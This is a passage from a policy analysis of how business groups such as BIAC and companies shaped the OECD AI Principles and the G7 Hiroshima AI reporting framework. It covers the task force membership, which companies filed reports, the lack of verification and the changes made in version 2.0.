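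The addition on responsible conduct is closer to what the unions had wanted. On adoption day in 2019, TUAC had called for linking the design and use of AI to existing instruments on responsible business conduct and decent work. Its 2024 statement to ministers included a section called "Humans in control of artificial intelligence" (TUAC, 2024). After the meeting, TUAC's *OECD Ministerial Council overlooks collective bargaining and social dialogue* criticised the ministers' general statement for failing to mention unions. The revised AI Recommendation, however, still refers to social dialogue.

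### BIAC's 2026 position

BIAC set out its fullest position on AI policy in February 2026, in *Business Perspectives on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*. The paper covers nine areas, from trade to agriculture. It uses the OECD's revised definition of an AI system and presents its recommendations as building on the Principles.

BIAC wants tiered regulation, with stricter requirements for greater risks. It wants governments to build on existing laws and standards and make new rules fit with those on data protection and intellectual property. Companies could then tailor their precautions to "actual risks" and avoid unnecessary ones. BIAC also wants laws to define precisely who and what they cover, and it asks for sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. It wants requirements to be compatible across countries so that firms do not face a different regime in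 each market.

BIAC supports free data flows and wants governments to avoid data localisation rules, partly for technical reasons. It says that models trained on data from many countries are more accurate and less biased, and gives examples from medicine, farming and cyberattack detection. It adds that companies subject to localisation rules may be unable to use the best AI services from abroad.

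In the section on trade, BIAC also describes the "mandated disclosure of model weights or source code" as a barrier that governments should aim to reduce. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. BIAC does support companies that choose to release their weights responsibly.

Some of the requests would bring AI suppliers more customers as well as lighter rules. For example, BIAC urges governments to adopt "AI-first" strategies for their own administration and to simplify procurement through framework agreements with technology suppliers.

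### Who checks the company's judgement?

The most serious problem with this position is verification. A flexible, risk-based system depends heavily on how a company judges its own risks. If the company also does not have to disclose its code or weights, regulators, workers and customers may have little information to check that judgement against.

The unions have made a related complaint about newer OECD guidance on AI. TUAC's *Risk-agnostic approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* objects that the guidance does not discuss specific risks, and argues that unions could have used such a discussion to find gaps between OECD standards and what companies do. The complaint is about that guidance, not the Principles, but it applies to any standard that leaves companies to decide which risks count.

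BIAC partly answers this by supporting regulation that is enforceable as well as flexible, and shared tools for measuring and documenting risks and for giving people redress. It also says that openness to data flows should not lead to "a race to the bottom" in regulation, and that countries should agree on baseline requirements. Shared tests would help because an auditor can learn a good deal about a system's behaviour without seeing its code.

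BIAC's passage on disclosure does not distinguish between publishing a model's weights and showing them to a regulator in confidence. Publication could give away a company's main asset and help people misuse the model. Those are much weaker reasons for refusing a confidential inspection, and a ban on both would leave regulators dependent on what the company chose to show them.

### Four demands beside the text

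| Demand in BIAC's 2026 paper | Closest wording in the current Principles | Result | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based rules built on existing law | AI actors manage risks at each phase (1.5); governments review and adapt their frameworks (2.3) | Partly matched | The Principles |
| Interoperable rules across borders | Governments cooperate to promote interoperable governance and policy environments (2.3) | Matched | BIAC's general request of January 2019; governments added the wording in 2024 |
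| Free cross-border data flows and no data localisation | Governments consider ways to support safe, fair, legal and ethical data sharing (2.2), with nothing about borders | Absent | BIAC raised the subject in January 2019, before adoption |
| No mandated disclosure of model weights or source code | AI actors explain data sources and logic where feasible and useful (1.3), with nothing about weights or code | Absent | The Principles |

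The Principles only partly meet the first demand. BIAC wants governments to regulate in proportion to risk, whereas principle 1.5 is about companies managing it. The Recommendation's preamble recognises that existing laws already apply to AI, but adds that governments may need to develop new approaches, which is less reassuring for a company hoping to avoid new rules.

BIAC has pressed for free data flows since at least 2019, but the ten Principles still do not include them. This omission counts against the idea that business simply gets what it asks for. It may not be a defeat for business, though, because governments meant the Recommendation to complement older OECD standards. Before the 2024 revision, its preamble cited one of these, a Recommendation on privacy and "Transborder Flows of Personal Data".

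Interoperability is the change most likely to reflect business influence, since BIAC asked for it five years before governments put it in the heading. But BIAC's 2019 request was about digital regulation in general, and TUAC's 2018 list also includes a call to "avoid a fragmentation of rules and regulations". Governments also had their own reason to act, since AI policy initiatives were multiplying. The OECD gives this growth as the reason for the new wording, and its database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions by January 2024.

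BIAC wrote the 2026 paper after both revisions and based it on the Principles, so where the two agree, BIAC may have taken its language from governments. Only the interoperability request came early enough to have influenced the OECD, and governments could have reached the same wording without it.

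## How companies shaped and used the Hiroshima reporting framework

BIAC formally represented business in the talks on the OECD AI Principles. Companies had a more direct role in the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire about how organisations manage AI risks. The OECD lists by name the companies that helped develop it, and BIAC is not on the list.

### From a G7 summit to a questionnaire

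The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023, when generative AI was spreading quickly. Its leaders issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October that year, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The voluntary code sets out 11 actions, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, helping people recognise AI-generated content and developing technical standards.

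In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code. The monitoring covered only organisations that chose to apply it.

The OECD drafted a questionnaire with G7 governments and outside experts, and tested it from 9 July to 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, including AI developers, start-ups, academic bodies, and AI compliance and auditing firms. The G7's Italian presidency summarised the test in *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework* (2024) but did not name the participants. The next step was to compare the questionnaire with existing reporting schemes and remove duplication where possible. The OECD launched the finished version on 7 February 2025.

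### The task force

A task force also informed the questionnaire. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 members, of which 14 are companies or company units, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. The other three are the German AI research centre DFKI, the French testing laboratory LNE and SaferAI, a French non-profit. The list includes no trade union, consumer group or business federation.

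Business therefore held 82% of the places on the task force, compared with at most 41% of the places outside government delegations in the 2018–2019 expert group. The task force had less formal standing than that group, because G7 governments oversaw the draft separately. The OECD also had a practical reason to consult companies, since they would have to answer the questions. But they also had an interest in questions that were easy to answer, and the list does not show what any of them asked for.

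### BIAC's statement

BIAC published its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* on 14 April 2025, a day before the first reporting deadline. The statement calls the framework a "promising potential tool" for coherent global AI governance and stresses that companies report voluntarily and "at the discretion of individual organizations". It also supports common expectations for transparency and repeats BIAC's frequent call for compatible rules across countries.

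"Promising potential tool" is cautious praise, as one might expect from a text that many federations had to accept. BIAC neither urged its members to report nor proposed changes to the questions. It also did not claim to have helped write them, although USCIB had said that its members helped write the AI Principles when governments adopted them. BIAC credited "leading AI developers" with informing the OECD's work.

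The statement came seven months after the pilot and two months after the launch, too late to affect the first questionnaire. No BIAC submission for the pilot or the 2026 revision appears to be public. In its February 2026 paper on AI, BIAC cited the framework as a recent example of useful OECD work and again called it voluntary.

BIAC may still have contributed in private, possibly through Barry O'Brien, the nominee for the business seat on the GPAI steering group. But large developers didn't need BIAC to represent their views. Microsoft and NEC, which have both supplied co-chairs of BIAC's digital committee, sat on the task force themselves.

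### One question and one answer

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, covering:

- how the organisation evaluates risks
- how it manages them and keeps its systems secure
- what it publishes about its systems
- internal governance and incidents
- the labelling of AI-generated content
- safety research
- wider benefits to society

Reports had no page limit. The longest in 2025 was Microsoft's, at 60 pages. Anthropic's was 10 pages and OpenAI's was 30, according to the appendix to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

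One question in the first section is about how an organisation identifies and evaluates risks throughout a system's life. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Microsoft lists several practices, including impact assessments, customer feedback and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

Microsoft then describes an automated test in which one AI model plays a hostile user and talks to the AI system being tested, while another judges each exchange using instructions written by human experts. Microsoft compares the judging model's judgements with those of people and adjusts the instructions accordingly. It uses the judged exchanges to calculate measures of risk, which help it choose safeguards. In 2024 it extended the tests to election information and to the reproduction of protected material such as song lyrics.

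The answer gives a fair idea of Microsoft's method but omits how often any system failed, how often the AI judge agreed with people and what result would stop a release. Microsoft answered only "yes" when asked, two questions later, whether it uses incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to help identify risks.

### Who reported, and who did not

Thirteen companies pledged at the launch to complete the questionnaire, according to the OECD's *How the G7’s new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (2025). Twelve completed it in April 2025, and Amazon followed at the end of October. The OECD's announcement of the first reports, *A milestone in international AI transparency* (2025), lists 19 organisations. Six more reports by the end of December brought the total to 25.

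The group was more varied than the phrase "advanced AI" suggests. It included a South Korean preparatory school and a German consultancy, which used its report to describe the advice it gives clients. TELUS Digital, part of a Canadian telecoms group, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 of the framework when the OECD launched it in May 2026. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September. Nine came from France, which held the G7 presidency and had produced none in 2025. Reports from four more organisations appeared in November, after which the OECD's list held 60 reports from 44 organisations.

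Organisations have kept the second set of pledges less reliably than the first. Of the roughly 55 organisations the OECD named in May, only about 20 had a new report on the OECD's site by the end of November. Others may still submit reports, because the OECD has moved the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027.

The task force's own record is mixed:

| Task force members | Reports by the end of November 2026 |
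|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI | 2025 and 2026 |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 2025 and apparently 2026, in Google's name |
| Amazon Web Services | 2025 only, in Amazon's name |
| OpenText | 2026 only |
| Databricks, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Mistral AI | None |
| DFKI, LNE, SaferAI | None |

The last row matters least, since a testing laboratory or a small non-profit has less to report about building AI. Meta and Mistral AI are harder to excuse because both develop advanced models and helped with the questionnaire. Mistral AI was among those that pledged in May 2026, but Meta was not.

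### Does anyone check the answers?

Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance" of its report. Organisations attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and the OECD may ask them for supporting information that it does not publish.

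Under the rules, the OECD can remove an organisation from the public list of participants if the organisation gave information it did not believe to be true or acted inconsistently with its report. Without routine checks, though, OECD staff would probably depend on a journalist, a researcher or an employee to bring them evidence of a breach.

Missed deadlines are easier to detect. The same rules require a report every 12 months and allow the OECD to delist organisations that fall behind. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not filed again under their own names by the end of November 2026, more than a year after their first reports. Elsewhere the OECD "invites" annual updates, so it is unclear how strictly it means to apply the rule.

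The Brookings assessment is the most thorough outside review of the first round. Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and received 110 survey responses. They found that most answers in the reports were general and hard to verify. Companies described tests but rarely included error rates or benchmark results, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Some large developers relied on links to their own policies, which they can change after filing the report.

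The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations wrote about the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on its models. Hersey (2025) likewise attributed the wide variation partly to the unstructured form in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*.

Brookings receives unrestricted donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which filed reports, and one of the assessment's ten contributors has since joined Amazon Web Services. These ties are less troubling because the assessment did not praise the companies' candour. The assessment's survey is a weaker source than its reading of the reports, because the respondents came through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels and may not represent the wider AI community.

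### What version 2.0 changed

Version 2.0 keeps the seven themes but separates model developers, application developers and companies that deploy AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with space for an explanation. New questions cover AI agents, which can carry out tasks with some independence. Organisations can also refer to tools in an OECD catalogue instead of describing them. The OECD particularly wanted to attract smaller firms, and it estimated in the pilot instructions that the form would take three to four hours to complete.

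Companies also helped develop this version. Microsoft took part in an informal OECD-led task force that developed it, according to IT Brief Australia's account of a Microsoft report. Salesforce, which is not on the published list of 17, says it also contributed. The OECD tested the new form with organisations from seven countries and took advice from individual experts.

Several changes match what the first participants requested. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first round, records requests for structured answers, separate tracks for developers and deployers, and updates to cover new risks such as agents. Because these requests were specific and came before the changes, they are better evidence of business influence than BIAC's general calls for compatible rules. The evidence is still incomplete, because Bogen and colleagues recommended separate guidance for different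 roles and a mix of structured and open questions in January 2026, four months before the launch. They wanted these changes so that outsiders could compare companies. The OECD could have made the same revisions in response to either group.

The tick-boxes have made practices easier to count. *Governing agentic AI* (Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi, OECD, 1 December 2026) reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Their use ranges from a handful of internal research agents to agent features in thousands of product releases.

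Twenty of the 26 organisations reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they cover agents in risk management over a system's life. Only eight described assessing the whole system around the model, including the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach and the other systems it connects to. The low figure is a useful warning, because an agent with access to a company's payment system can do damage that the same model could not do in a chat window. But the figures are based on what organisations reported, so they may miss firms that assess the whole system without saying so, and they don't measure how well any firm does it.

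### The argument over voluntary reporting

Companies' main argument for the framework is that one public report could replace several overlapping ones. In its 2025 report, Microsoft wrote that the schemes it deals with share core expectations on assessing and reducing risk, reporting incidents and governance. In a guest post for the OECD, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Paula Goldman of Salesforce argues more broadly that differing national definitions of risk and transparency hold back responsible use of AI, and that companies need a common framework and language.

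The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* provides some evidence for the overlap. In it, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter of the French AI safety centre CeSIA compare version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. They report that 80% of the questions relate to EU requirements and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partly. A company that has done its EU paperwork can reuse much of the evidence, but it still has to fill in a second form, and doing so does not release it from any EU obligation.

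Several first-round participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Customers and competitors can read the published reports, whereas much of what a company prepares for a regulator stays private.

The claim of a competitive advantage is less convincing. A careful company gains an advantage only if customers can tell it apart from a careless one. Yet first-round participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would punish honesty and discourage companies from taking part. This worry is reasonable because a company that admits a weakness could score below one that hides it. But without comparable results or outside checks, a company can get as much credit for a well-written report as for good practice. Bogen and colleagues add that companies may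 resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices.

A more basic limit is that reporting is voluntary. Anthropic and Google have published reports, but Meta has not. Bogen and colleagues suggest that organisations disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, who did the review and what it found. They also suggest that governments and large customers consider the reports when choosing suppliers, which would give companies that don't report a commercial reason to do so.
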